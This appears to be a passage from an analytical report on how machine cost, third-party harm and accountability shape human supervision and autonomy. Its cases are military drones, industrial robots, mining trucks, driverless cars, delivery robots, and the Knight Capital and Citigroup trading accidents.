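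A low price most clearly affects what operators do when a satellite's reliability is in doubt. SpaceX says it prefers to bring satellites down and replace them based on long-term forecasts, and accepts that many of them would never have failed. On 8 March 2026 alone, it began removing more than 40 older-model satellites from orbit, nearly all after less than five years of service. Perseverance's engineers, who can't replace the rover, found at least 46 unreliable bits in one processor's memory and wrote software to work around them.

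## Observed practice with military drones

For years, an American soldier who lost a small drone could face an investigation and a cut in pay. The Pentagon classed every drone as "nonexpendable" property, so units had to account for each one. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's drone policy changes expected to help soldiers fly through red tape*, a loss often led to a Financial Liability Investigation of Property Loss (FLIPL), even in combat. In October 2024, Colonel Nick Ryan, who directs the Army's capability office for drones, said some units had become reluctant to fly small drones at all. Soldiers called one model the "flying FLIPL" and preferred to keep it on a shelf.

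In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to treat small drones as consumable supplies, like ammunition. The order is close to a natural experiment on accountability, because it changed the liability for losing a drone while the drones, their prices and the damage they could do stayed the same.

### Drones left on the shelf

The investigations into lost drones made little financial sense. Breaking Defense's *Army to soldiers* (2025) reported that Greg Besaw, an Army logistics officer, put the cost of each one at $8,000 to $9,000 in a sergeant's time. If a unit loses a $2,000 drone on one flight in twenty, the lost drones cost it an average of $100 per flight, and the investigations, at $8,500 each, add another $425.

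The soldier operating a drone faced different incentives. The whole unit benefited if the drone found the enemy, but the soldier might have to pay for it if it hit a tree. Nobody investigated when a drone stayed on the shelf. The formula for when supervision is worthwhile assumes that the system will run either way, but these soldiers could also refuse to use it. More accountability for a cheap machine therefore led them to use it less rather than supervise it more closely.

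Ryan also said that soldiers in combat zones sometimes take risks to recover a crashed drone and avoid the investigation, which the drone's price can't explain.

Army officials replied that the rules had always been more flexible than soldiers believed. If nobody had been negligent, a commander could sign a memo writing off a drone that soldiers couldn't retrieve. Sydney Smith, who directs supply policy at Army headquarters, blamed the misunderstanding on the Army's property manual, which put its chapters on liability first. Smith also traced the caution to Iraq and Afghanistan, where some drones strayed into other territory and people there exploited what they found. "Our culture [is] almost a presumption of guilt," Smith said. Soldiers were therefore cautious because they thought they faced more liability than the rules imposed.

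The rank needed to sign off on a loss depended on the drone's value. A lieutenant colonel or civilian equivalent could sign off if the drone was worth less than $10,000 and had no sensitive parts. A colonel could sign off on losses below $250,000, and a general had to do so above that or if the drone contained a controlled item. Like the military's accident classes, this rule ties scrutiny after a loss to the value of the machine.

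The evidence for what happened in the units is thin. It comes mainly from Ryan, whose job gave him a reason to stress whatever kept drones on the ground, and nobody has published a count of flights before and after the change. The case also concerns permission to fly. A soldier who left a drone on the shelf was deciding whether to use it, not how much to let it steer itself, so the case shows that personal liability can restrict the use of cheap drones but not that it restricts their autonomy.

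### What the Pentagon relaxed

The Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), an order by Hegseth, reclassified drones in Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), as "consumable commodities, not durable property". Hegseth justified the change by price, writing that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes" and should be cheap and quick to replace. But the category is defined by weight, so it includes a 50-pound drone full of expensive sensors and excludes a cheap 60-pound one.

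The order also moved authority down to colonels and Navy captains, who could now buy, test and train with small drones and authorise their units to operate them, but couldn't delegate that authority further. TWZ's *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops* (2025) compares the new status of small drones to that of hand grenades.

Checks before use also became lighter. Hegseth exempted most small drones from airworthiness requirements and told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to drop them from the military's common minimum training standards, leaving each service to set its own. Contracting officers would now be rated partly on speed of delivery. NASA similarly does less testing on class D missions because it accepts more failures.

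Autonomy got much less attention. The same commanders could test autonomous small drones, but only non-lethal ones, in controlled environments and in coordination with whoever ran the base. Hegseth left in place directive 3000.09, which requires special approvals for weapons that select their own targets. He also required drones bought under the new authority to stay on closed networks separate from the Pentagon's. That restriction is unrelated to the drone's price, since even a consumable drone can do expensive damage if it carries malicious software into a military network.

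So being cheap brought these drones less paperwork, less testing and fewer common training rules, and hardly any more freedom in flight.

### After the order

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that by February 2026 Ryan was saying liability investigations should no longer worry soldiers or their commanders. Yet the Army was still deciding whether to call small drones attritable, consumable, expendable or durable, seven months after Hegseth had chosen "consumable". The Army has also kept the investigations, and the U.S. Army's *From Regulation to Reality*, on its revised property rules, lists an electronic version among the improvements.

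Even a clear increase in flying after July 2025 would be hard to attribute to the change in liability. Hegseth changed the rules on buying, testing and training on the same day, and officers across the Army knew that he wanted more drones in the air.

Fear of blame also affects the officials who must approve purchases and tests. Olsen, Hillion and Smith (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, studied the 173rd Airborne Brigade in Italy, drawing on more than 35 hours of interviews there and elsewhere in the military and industry. They found that these officials tend to refuse requests because "approval carries personal risk, whereas denial does not". One warrant officer had learned that a request was automatically refused if it contained the word "jamming" but got through if it said "transmitting", although the equipment did the same thing. A team in the brigade estimated that approvals take up 60%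 of the time between deciding to buy something and being able to deploy it. Despite Hegseth's order, a $25,000 limit also remained on what the brigade commander can buy without significant outside approval.

This was a graduate student project for the brigade, and one of its authors had commanded a company there. It is good evidence of how people in that brigade see the system, but weaker evidence about the rest of the Army. Still, it describes the same incentive that kept drones unused. An official may be blamed for an accident after saying yes but loses nothing by saying no.

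Olsen and colleagues also describe a loss that supervision caused. During an exercise in Croatia, a company commander ordered a soldier to fly a daytime-only drone on a night surveillance mission. The soldier warned that the drone had no night vision and that he would lose sight of where it was going. The commander overruled him, the soldier lost visual contact at 200 metres, and the unit never recovered the drone. In the formula, a supervisor either catches an error or misses it, but here the commander introduced the error, and closer attention would not have helped.

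The Daily Beast, summarizing a CBS News report, described a small drone that exploded while Army Special Forces soldiers were troubleshooting it, leaving one with cuts and a concussion. The accident involved explosives, not autonomy. An Army explosives safety specialist suspected static electricity or a stray current through a poorly secured switch, and warned that the Pentagon was in such a rush that people were ignoring "basic explosive safety principles". One accident isn't enough to tell whether accidents have become more common, but it does show why a low replacement cost is a poor reason to skip checks on a drone that carries explosives, since it can injure the soldiers handling it.

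On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon, by then calling itself the Department of War, moved some authority back to the centre. Its *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) created a single manager for most of the military's uncrewed systems, including aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds. The manager sets safety certification standards and can halt the fielding of any system, which strengthens central control over design assurance, but has no say in how commanders use the systems in operations. Hegseth gave slow fielding as the reason for the change, so it was not necessarily a response to accidents.

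Units have also struggled to integrate drones permanently. In August 2026 the Army announced that an experimental drone battalion in Europe would go back to being airborne infantry (Sampson, 2026, *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe*). The battalion had existed for less than a year. In September a bipartisan group of legislators asked the Army to explain the decision (Sampson, 2026, *The Army shut down a specialized drone unit*).

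### The cheapest drones need a person at the controls

The cheapest military drones do not fly themselves, so autonomy does not consistently increase as price falls. This comparison includes cruise missiles because they are also uncrewed aircraft that their owners expect to lose.

| System | Approximate price | Does its owner expect it back? | What steers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person-view drone | Hundreds of dollars | Usually not | A person watching through its camera |
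| Tomahawk cruise missile | $1 million to $1.8 million | No | Its own guidance system |
| Reaper | Tens of millions of dollars | Yes | A remote crew |
| Planned uncrewed fighter | $25 million to $30 million | Yes, though it will fly high-risk missions | AI flight controls |
| Global Hawk | More than any of these | Yes | Mostly its own software, on a programmed route |

Neither an aircraft's price nor its expendability predicts how much autonomy it has. The cheapest aircraft in the table has the least autonomy, while the Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, has a great deal. Two expendable systems are at opposite extremes of autonomy, as are two expensive ones. Larger attack drones also often have more autonomy than smaller ones. The Heritage Foundation's *Countering the Drone Threat* describes Group 3 drones, which weigh more than 55 pounds, as typically flying a programmed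 route without direct operator control.

Steering is only one kind of decision, however. Klare (2025) reports in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* that the Air Force wants the planned fighters, which would accompany crewed jets, to seek out enemy aircraft and air defences and to engage them on their own once a pilot has authorised it. Such an aircraft could fly with almost complete autonomy and still need a person's permission to attack. People likewise make some of the decisions for a Global Hawk before take-off, when they program its route.

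Autonomy adds to a drone's cost, which helps explain why the cheapest drones lack it. A 2023 analysis published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered Replicator, a Pentagon plan to field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within two years. Under the analysis's assumptions about quantities and budget, the average system could cost between $8,000 and $400,000. Each system would need enough onboard computing to support its autonomy, and more autonomy would make it more complex and therefore more expensive. CSET therefore expected most of the autonomy to be simple.

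The number of hours a drone flies matters as much as its price. If equipment that lets a drone steer itself costs $1,000 per aircraft and an operator's time costs $30 an hour, the owner of a $500 drone that flies once, for 20 minutes, would triple the drone's price to save $10 of labour. On an aircraft that flies for 1,000 hours, the same equipment would save $30,000 of labour. Replacing the operator of an expendable drone is therefore a poor use of money, unless the owner has another reason to do it.

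Jamming can justify giving even a cheap drone more autonomy. CSET points out that a drone that needs no link to its operator can keep working when an enemy jams the signal. For example, if reconnaissance drones cost $500 each and jamming stops 80% of them, each completed flight costs $2,500 in drones. If $1,000 of extra equipment per drone let them fly without a link and cut the failures to 20%, a completed flight would cost $1,875, making the more expensive drone the better buy. Jamming, like distance in spaceflight, prevents an operator's commands from arriving when the machine needs them.

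This reasoning should apply most strongly in Ukraine, whose forces were losing up to 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to CSET. Yet *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 commentary by Richard Drake for the British defence institute RUSI, says that most attritable drones still have one operator each. Even so, Ukraine is ahead of other countries, where several people typically run one system. Guidance that takes over for part of a flight could still make a large difference without changing Ukraine's ratio, because each drone would still need its operator for the rest of the flight.

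### Pilots and political cost

Similar aircraft can also have different amounts of autonomy because different organisations fly them. The Army's Gray Eagle is closely related to the Air Force's Predator, but it lands automatically, while Air Force pilots landed the Predator by hand from a ground station. Price doesn't explain the difference, and neither does the danger to others, which is about the same when either aircraft comes down on a runway. Accident rates would help to show whether landing by hand caused more accidents, but the two services also had different crews and flew in different places, so the landing system might not fully explain any difference in those rates. The Air Force has since adopted automatic landing for the Predator's successor, the Reaper.

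Political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that choices like these follow from how each service sees itself. At a Hoover Institution event for their 2025 book, *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Schneider said the way the US buys weapons is "not strictly rational". The Air Force is more open to uncrewed aircraft than the other services, but it favours ones that do the work of its crewed fighters, preferably with a pilot in charge of them. These choices are also influenced by a belief many officers took from Vietnam, that the public will stop supporting a war if too many Americans die. Remotely piloted aircraft fit both the Air Force's preference and this belief because they still need a pilot but don't put that pilot in danger.

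Schneider also mentioned underwater drones as an exception. Radio control works badly under water, so they need nearly full autonomy whatever their owners would prefer. She thinks this is one reason the Navy has been reluctant to invest in them. An organisation that dislikes giving up control may choose not to buy drones it can't control remotely, much as soldiers facing liability avoided flying theirs.

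In earlier work on what would make autonomous systems change the balance of military power, Schneider and Macdonald argue that the technologies with the deepest effects were those that reduced the economic or political burden of sustaining a war. English longbows mattered partly because a king could equip about 24 archers for what it cost to equip one knight. Schneider and Macdonald also argue that advantages in speed, range or precision, which enthusiasts usually emphasize, seldom last.

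Uncrewed systems can reduce both political damage and expense, but usually not at once. In a small conflict, leaders worry most about the political damage from losing their own people, killing the wrong people or starting a larger war. They want tight control, which requires good sensors, satellite links and remote crews, all expensive. In a long war against a major power, they need large numbers of systems that they can afford to lose. Cheap autonomy means leaving more to the machine and accepting more accidents, which matter less when a war is already very bloody. Schneider and Macdonald therefore recommend using cheap autonomous systems for jobs such as exhausting an enemy's supply of missiles, rather than as substitutes for crewed aircraft. They also warn against spending too much on helping each system survive, because that leaves the owner with a few expensive machines that need protection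 themselves.

The crews and communication links that let people control a Reaper are a large part of what it costs to run. If a researcher found that expensive drones had more people watching them, the supervision could be causing the expense, which is the reverse of the usual explanation. The choice between tight control and low cost would depend on third-party harm and accountability, because a mistake could lead to a wider war or the loss of public support.

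The argument relies on selected wars over seven centuries, and many things besides the price of weapons affected who won them. It implies that commanders will supervise a given drone less as the stakes of a conflict rise, because each mistake adds less to the harm the war is already doing. This prediction doesn't follow from price alone, and no one has tested whether commanders give the same drone more autonomy in a big war than in a small one.

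### One operator, many drones

Large numbers of cheap drones are useful only if someone can direct them all. In the RUSI commentary, Drake argues that human attention now limits what they can achieve. Training one operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. At one operator per drone, 1,000 drones would need 58 to 77 years of training time, and changes to the drones can mean more training. Drake cites an estimate that forces must update a drone's software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with the enemy's countermeasures. A single older, larger drone can also need 150 to 200 people, counting maintenance, flying and targeting crews.

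Drake's solution is to have one person supervise several drones. The operator would set objectives and limits, such as an area to search, and the software would navigate and keep the drones out of each other's way. The operator would step in to change the plan or authorise an attack. The operator would therefore set limits in advance and give approval instead of steering, which is also how many people work with AI agents.

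How many drones one person can supervise depends on how often each drone needs a decision. If each needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, ten drones take up all of the operator's time. In practice the limit would be lower, because the requests wouldn't arrive evenly. If all ten drones meet the enemy together, they will need ten decisions at once, when a wrong one does the most harm. The operator can then make the drones wait, approve requests without reading them, or let the software make more of the decisions. In his commentary, Drake proposes that the software rank alerts and flag when a person needs to intervene, which helps only if it ranks them correctly. He argues for this way of working but gives no measurements of how well operators do it.

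Having large numbers of drones also changes which failures an owner can accept. CSET notes that random losses are tolerable in an attritable system, but a systematic fault that causes repeated, significant losses is not. Catching such faults depends mostly on testing beforehand. The 2025 order reduced some of the checks on small drones just as the Pentagon planned to buy hundreds of thousands of them.

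As with Starlink, a low price encourages automation mainly because an army can buy more drones than it has people to fly them. But automation raises the price of each drone, so the army can afford fewer. By CSET's figures, $600 million buys 10,000 simple commercial-grade drones at $60,000 each, or 2,400 more capable military ones at $250,000 each. If each simple drone needed its own operator and one person could supervise ten military drones, the first fleet would need 10,000 operators and the second 240. An army might choose the simple drones if it is short of money and the military ones if it is short of people.

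US Army units may already be short of the attention needed to operate drones. Hegseth wanted every squad to have expendable drones by the end of 2026. Seck (October 2025) reported in *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* that the Army was finding a limit to how many uncrewed systems its units could handle.

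## Observed practice with industrial robots, mining trucks and driverless cars

A factory or mine can usually decide who comes near its machines, so it may run a very expensive machine with nobody close by while a much cheaper one works beside people all day. People would guard the expensive machine more carefully if price determined their level of care, but the cheaper one if harm to third parties did.

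### Robots behind fences and beside workers

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings. Freda and Pera (2025) write that both parts changed in February 2025, and that makers must now put each robot in Class I or Class II. The class depends on the most the arm could do with no safety function limiting it, so limiting a powerful robot's speed in software doesn't qualify it for Class I. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. Before the revision, every industrial robot had to meet the same requirements. The US standards body ANSI lists a new test for the maximum force of a Class I arm.

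Whoever installs the robot also has to assess the risk of the whole application. The revision added a clause on contact between moving parts and operators, according to IDEC, which sells safety equipment. Engineers usually consider how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. They use ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine controls, to convert these three factors into a required level of reliability from "a" to "e". If the injury could be serious, but people are rarely exposed and could avoid it, the safety function needs level c, which allows about one dangerous failure in 330,000 hours. If the injury could be serious and people are often exposed and couldn't avoid it, the function needs level e, which allows less than one in 10 million hours.

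The robot's price isn't one of the three factors. Suppose a $200,000 welding robot works behind a fence, and a $30,000 arm hands parts to a worker. The welding robot can move at full speed as long as it stops when someone opens the gate. The cheaper arm has to slow down near the worker or limit how hard it presses. The revision absorbed a 2016 specification that limited the force of pressing against a person's face to 65 newtons, roughly the weight of 6.6 kilograms, and against a hand to 140 newtons.

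Owners can also use an expensive robot near people. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the committee behind the standard avoids the word "cobot" because any robot can work alongside people with the right external equipment. The same robot therefore needs different protection in different places, even though its price is the same.

A safety committee has no reason to protect an owner's investment, so the standard can't show whether owners watch expensive robots more closely. Unattended factories are better evidence. Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has had a plant where robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision, even though a fault could ruin expensive machines and a lot of work. But Fanuc also sells robots, so the plant helps advertise them, and other owners may be more cautious.

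### Mining trucks on closed sites

Autonomous mining trucks are worth millions of dollars each. QMEB's *Resources multinational automates 90 per cent of trucks* reported that the mining company Newmont spent $150 million on automation at its Boddington mine near Perth, where 36 trucks now drive themselves. The whole project cost about $4.2 million per truck. Built In Chicago (2023), which interviewed staff at the truck maker Caterpillar, counted more than 590 such trucks at 25 mines, each about the size of a two-storey house. They had travelled 216 million miles in ten years without an injury. Nobody sits in the cab, and the people who oversee a site may be miles away.

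Mines can let trucks drive themselves because they control who gets near them. The New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) covers "autonomous operating zones", where machines may drive themselves, and how people enter and leave them. Mines have to assume that a collision with a truck could kill one or more people.

People still enter these zones to inspect and repair machines, maintain roads and change shifts on equipment that has drivers. Mines therefore also need emergency stops, sensors that detect people and a way to shut a truck down before anyone approaches it. The regulator warns that mine operators may be tempted to use the trucks in more and more ways without reassessing the risks, which would weaken the existing protections.

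In *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum (2015) recommends separating autonomous trucks from crewed vehicles where possible. It prefers removing a hazard to relying on procedures people must follow. Mines assess each risk by its likelihood and by the severity of "any injury or damage". Damage could include the loss of the truck's value, but the code's purpose is to protect workers.

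Removing the driver can even put the truck at more risk. The New South Wales regulator points out that a driver can see, hear, feel or smell a developing fault, and that delays in reaching a damaged machine can add to the financial loss. An owner whose priority was protecting expensive trucks might therefore keep drivers in them.

Removing drivers seems to have made mines safer. According to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), truck-related incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years in which it introduced autonomous trucks. The figure doesn't separate the effect of better driving from the effect of having fewer people and crewed trucks on the roads.

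It is harder to tell how closely controllers watch the trucks, because reliable public figures are scarce. The New South Wales guideline sets no limit on the number of trucks per controller, and the Western Australian code doesn't apply to remote operations centres. The mines are therefore good evidence that owners will run a very expensive machine without a driver, but weak evidence of how closely controllers monitor it.

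Fleet size and working hours help explain which trucks get autonomy first. In Caterpillar's *Cat MineStar Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem*, the executive Denise Johnson contrasts mines that run more than 100 autonomous trucks around the clock with a new project to automate four smaller trucks in a quarry that works ten hours a day. If each driver works 40 hours a week, 100 trucks at such a mine would need about 420 drivers, while the quarry would need five, assuming a five-day week. Much of the setup cost is the same at both sites, so automation pays off sooner at the mine.

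### Driverless cars and delivery robots

Taxis and delivery robots have to share the street. On 17 February 2026, Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, though some cars would have been parked or charging. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the agents' time on duty, including waiting, came to less than two minutes per ride.

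In letters to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, and six other companies described what their remote staff do. Waymo's remote staff don't watch the cars continuously. A car in an ambiguous situation asks them for advice, which takes seconds to arrive. The car can reject the advice, and has usually resolved the problem before they answer. At May Mobility, remote staff may have to approve a manoeuvre outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, much as a user answers an AI agent's approval prompt. Aurora designs its trucks to be able to pull over safely if nobody answers.

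Remote staff seldom drive the cars themselves. Tesla lets them do so only as a last resort. They may take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they may not drive it faster than 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training.

Operators seem to watch delivery robots more closely. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study based on industry interviews, found that many companies have someone watching the robots by default. One interviewee estimated that one person typically handles three robots, and that Starship, one of the more advanced companies, had reached about seven per person. Another interviewee's company had one operator per robot until recently. These are individual estimates, and the ratios may have improved since.

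Starship's fleet is about the same size as Waymo's. In April, Starship Technologies (2026) reported more than 3,000 robots and 10 million deliveries. If half the robots were out at once and each operator handled seven, Starship would need about 214 people on duty, three times as many as Waymo.

Serve Robotics had more than 2,000 robots at the end of 2025. Its *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report to US regulators, says that remote supervisors monitor the fleet by video and help robots at some road crossings. One supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once, but the company doesn't give a ratio.

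| Machine | Published staffing | What remote staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars | About 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars | Answer questions from the car and suggest paths |
| Tesla robotaxis | None | Answer requests for help; drive at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort |
| Aurora trucks | None | Give information or advice when a truck asks |
| Serve robots | One supervisor for several deliveries | Watch by video and help when needed, such as at crossings |
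| Typical delivery robots | About one person for three robots, by one estimate | Watch, give simple commands and sometimes drive |

### Why the cheaper machine needs more help

On the available figures, delivery robots get at least as much attention from their operators as driverless taxis do, so neither price nor potential harm to third parties correctly predicts attention here. The robots cost far less than the taxis and can do much less harm. Serve argues that its robots are safer than cars because they carry less kinetic energy. A 2,000-kilogram car at 30 miles per hour has about 150 times the energy of a 100-kilogram robot at 11 miles per hour, the top speed of Serve's latest model.

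The cost of making a machine need less help explains how much autonomy it gets better than the cost of losing it does. Waymo can spread the cost of good sensors and years of software development over many paid rides, while a robot delivering a takeaway meal earns little per trip. When Marketplace (2023) visited the delivery company Coco, people working from home were steering its robots with Xbox controllers. Coco had chosen to start with remote drivers while competitors spent heavily on full autonomy. The cheapest military drones also have a person at the controls because autonomy would add too much to their price.

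Cheap hardware can limit human control too. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* said that companies fit as few sensors as possible to commercial robots and won't add more just for remote driving. Companies therefore prefer operators to send simple commands, such as "go" or a point on a map, which also lets each operator handle more robots. Another interviewee hoped that one person would eventually manage as many as 100 tasks at once.

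Staffing also changes as the software improves, even if the price of the vehicle stays the same. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars now send fewer requests for help per mile. At Motional, another driverless car company, about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 involved getting round unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. That problem became a smaller share of the work, but the total amount of help may not have fallen.

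Speed has a clearer effect on the kind of control people can use. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 8.7 metres in that time, while a robot at 11 miles per hour travels 1.5 metres. A person can steer a slow robot through a video link fairly safely, but a fast car has to make its own emergency decisions. In this case, the greater danger to others is a reason to grant more autonomy, because a remote operator's commands would arrive too late, much as they would for a distant spacecraft.

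Remote staff also handle many tasks that have little to do with safety. They free stuck robots, ask people to stop blocking the way and help customers open the robot's lid. A cheap robot may need a lot of attention because it often gets stuck or knocked over.

### Differences in what companies count

Waymo's 43 cars per agent and the delivery companies' three to seven robots per person differ partly because the ratios are defined differently. Waymo's figure is its whole fleet divided by the number of staff who answer requests. The robot figures are estimates of how many machines one person handles at a time, often while watching them. Zoox says its staff monitor its driverless taxis but aren't "in the loop" until a car sends a request for help. Motional says it has "Remote Vehicle Assistance" but no remote assistance operators.

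Van der Hoeven reports in *Starship Robots Perform 10 Million Autonomous Deliveries* that Starship's robots operate without active human supervision, while the interviewee's estimate implies that one person is responsible for about seven of them. Both could be true if that person mostly waits for requests for help.

The most useful missing figure is how often people intervene. Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose it, and that no federal standards cover remote assistance. Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, though the same letter gave the numbers of agents and cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey had asked the US road-safety regulator to investigate.

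More human help isn't always safer. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Serve designs its robots to brake automatically if a supervisor steers them towards a collision, and argues that robots that depend mainly on human oversight can't reach the highest levels of safety.

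Staffing ratios also leave out people who don't work for the robot company. During the fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), shop and restaurant workers described carrying orders outside, loading the robots and checking a separate app. If a worker didn't open the lid in time, the app kept beeping and then someone called.

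## Accident reports from trading and from software agents

A trading program or coding agent can cause huge losses, but it costs almost nothing to replace, less even than a delivery robot. If replacement cost determined supervision, people would hardly watch these programs. Accident reports describe how closely people were watching in some of the worst cases, and why watching often didn't help.

### Knight Capital's forgotten server

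In 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Some of it went through SMARS, an automatic router that took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until the customer's order was filled. In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, SMARS built up unwanted positions on which Knight lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

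The trouble started with a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders if turned on. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight SMARS servers.

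- **From 27 July:** A technician installed the new code but missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.
- **1 August, 8:01 a.m.:** Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- **9:30 a.m.:** The market opened. Orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept sending new orders without stopping.
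- **During the next 45 minutes:** Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on Power Peg there too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, 212 customer orders had become 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. As a result, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

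Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collecting the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If those positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million within a second, much too fast for a person to react.

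The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. If the check took an hour and cost $100, the expected-loss formula would justify it for even a 1 in 4.6 million chance of preventing a $460 million loss. This cheap form of design assurance would have been much more useful than closer supervision during the run.

Knight itself bore the $460 million loss, so a lack of accountability doesn't explain the missing check. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had lost in the accident.

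### Citigroup's mistyped sale

Citigroup's mistaken sale of 2 May 2022 began when a London trader, who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, typed that figure into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated.

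A pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, of which only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without reading them all, and did. A second pop-up showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the amounts stopped at each stage:

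| Control | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | About $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions after selling began | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | Everything still unsold | None |

The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. This was 0.3% of the mistaken order and 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

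The losses could have been much larger, but the trader had chosen an algorithm that split the orders into small pieces and spread them over the day, which left time to notice the mistake. Knight's router, by contrast, had sent its orders in rapid succession.

The London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket. Such a limit would have stopped the whole order, and Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013. London did have a limit for each stock, but it was $2 billion, which Citigroup later cut to $250 million.

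Two teams were supposed to catch errors like this while trades were under way, but the trader found the mistake without help from either. One team had started covering for colleagues on leave eight minutes before the order, and it didn't act on 284 alerts. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts that the trading system generated when it suspended orders. That team emailed the first team about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

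The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, together more than the trading loss. The PRA considered the failures worse because both it and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

### Limits that grow with the possible loss

The main US rule on these risks is older than the Knight accident. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to have controls that reject orders in two situations:

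- The order would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance.
- The order looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it duplicates another order.

The broker must keep direct control of these financial checks and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The EU's technical standard, known as RTS 6, is more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) combines several forms of oversight:

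- **Before use:** Firms test algorithms away from live markets, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm or substantial update.
- **Before each order:** Software checks the order's price, value and volume, and limits how many messages the firm sends. If a strategy repeats too many times, the system shuts off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- **During trading:** The trader and an independent risk team both monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds of a problem.
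- **In an emergency:** The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the standard calls "kill functionality".

Alerts alone wouldn't have been enough at Knight. The firm lost an average of about $170,000 a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate, it would have lost about $850,000 before an alert sent after five seconds, and each further minute would have cost another $10 million. The automatic limits therefore matter more than the person watching.

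Neither rule depends on what the trading program cost. Under RTS 6, firms must base their market and credit limits on factors such as their capital, trading strategy and risk tolerance. Testing requirements depend on how much an algorithm could disrupt the market, and the review of a change depends on its size. A free program and one that cost $10 million to write would therefore need similar limits if they traded the same shares in the same way with the same capital. A firm that gave the free program ten times as much money to trade with would have more reason to control it, though replacing it would cost no more.

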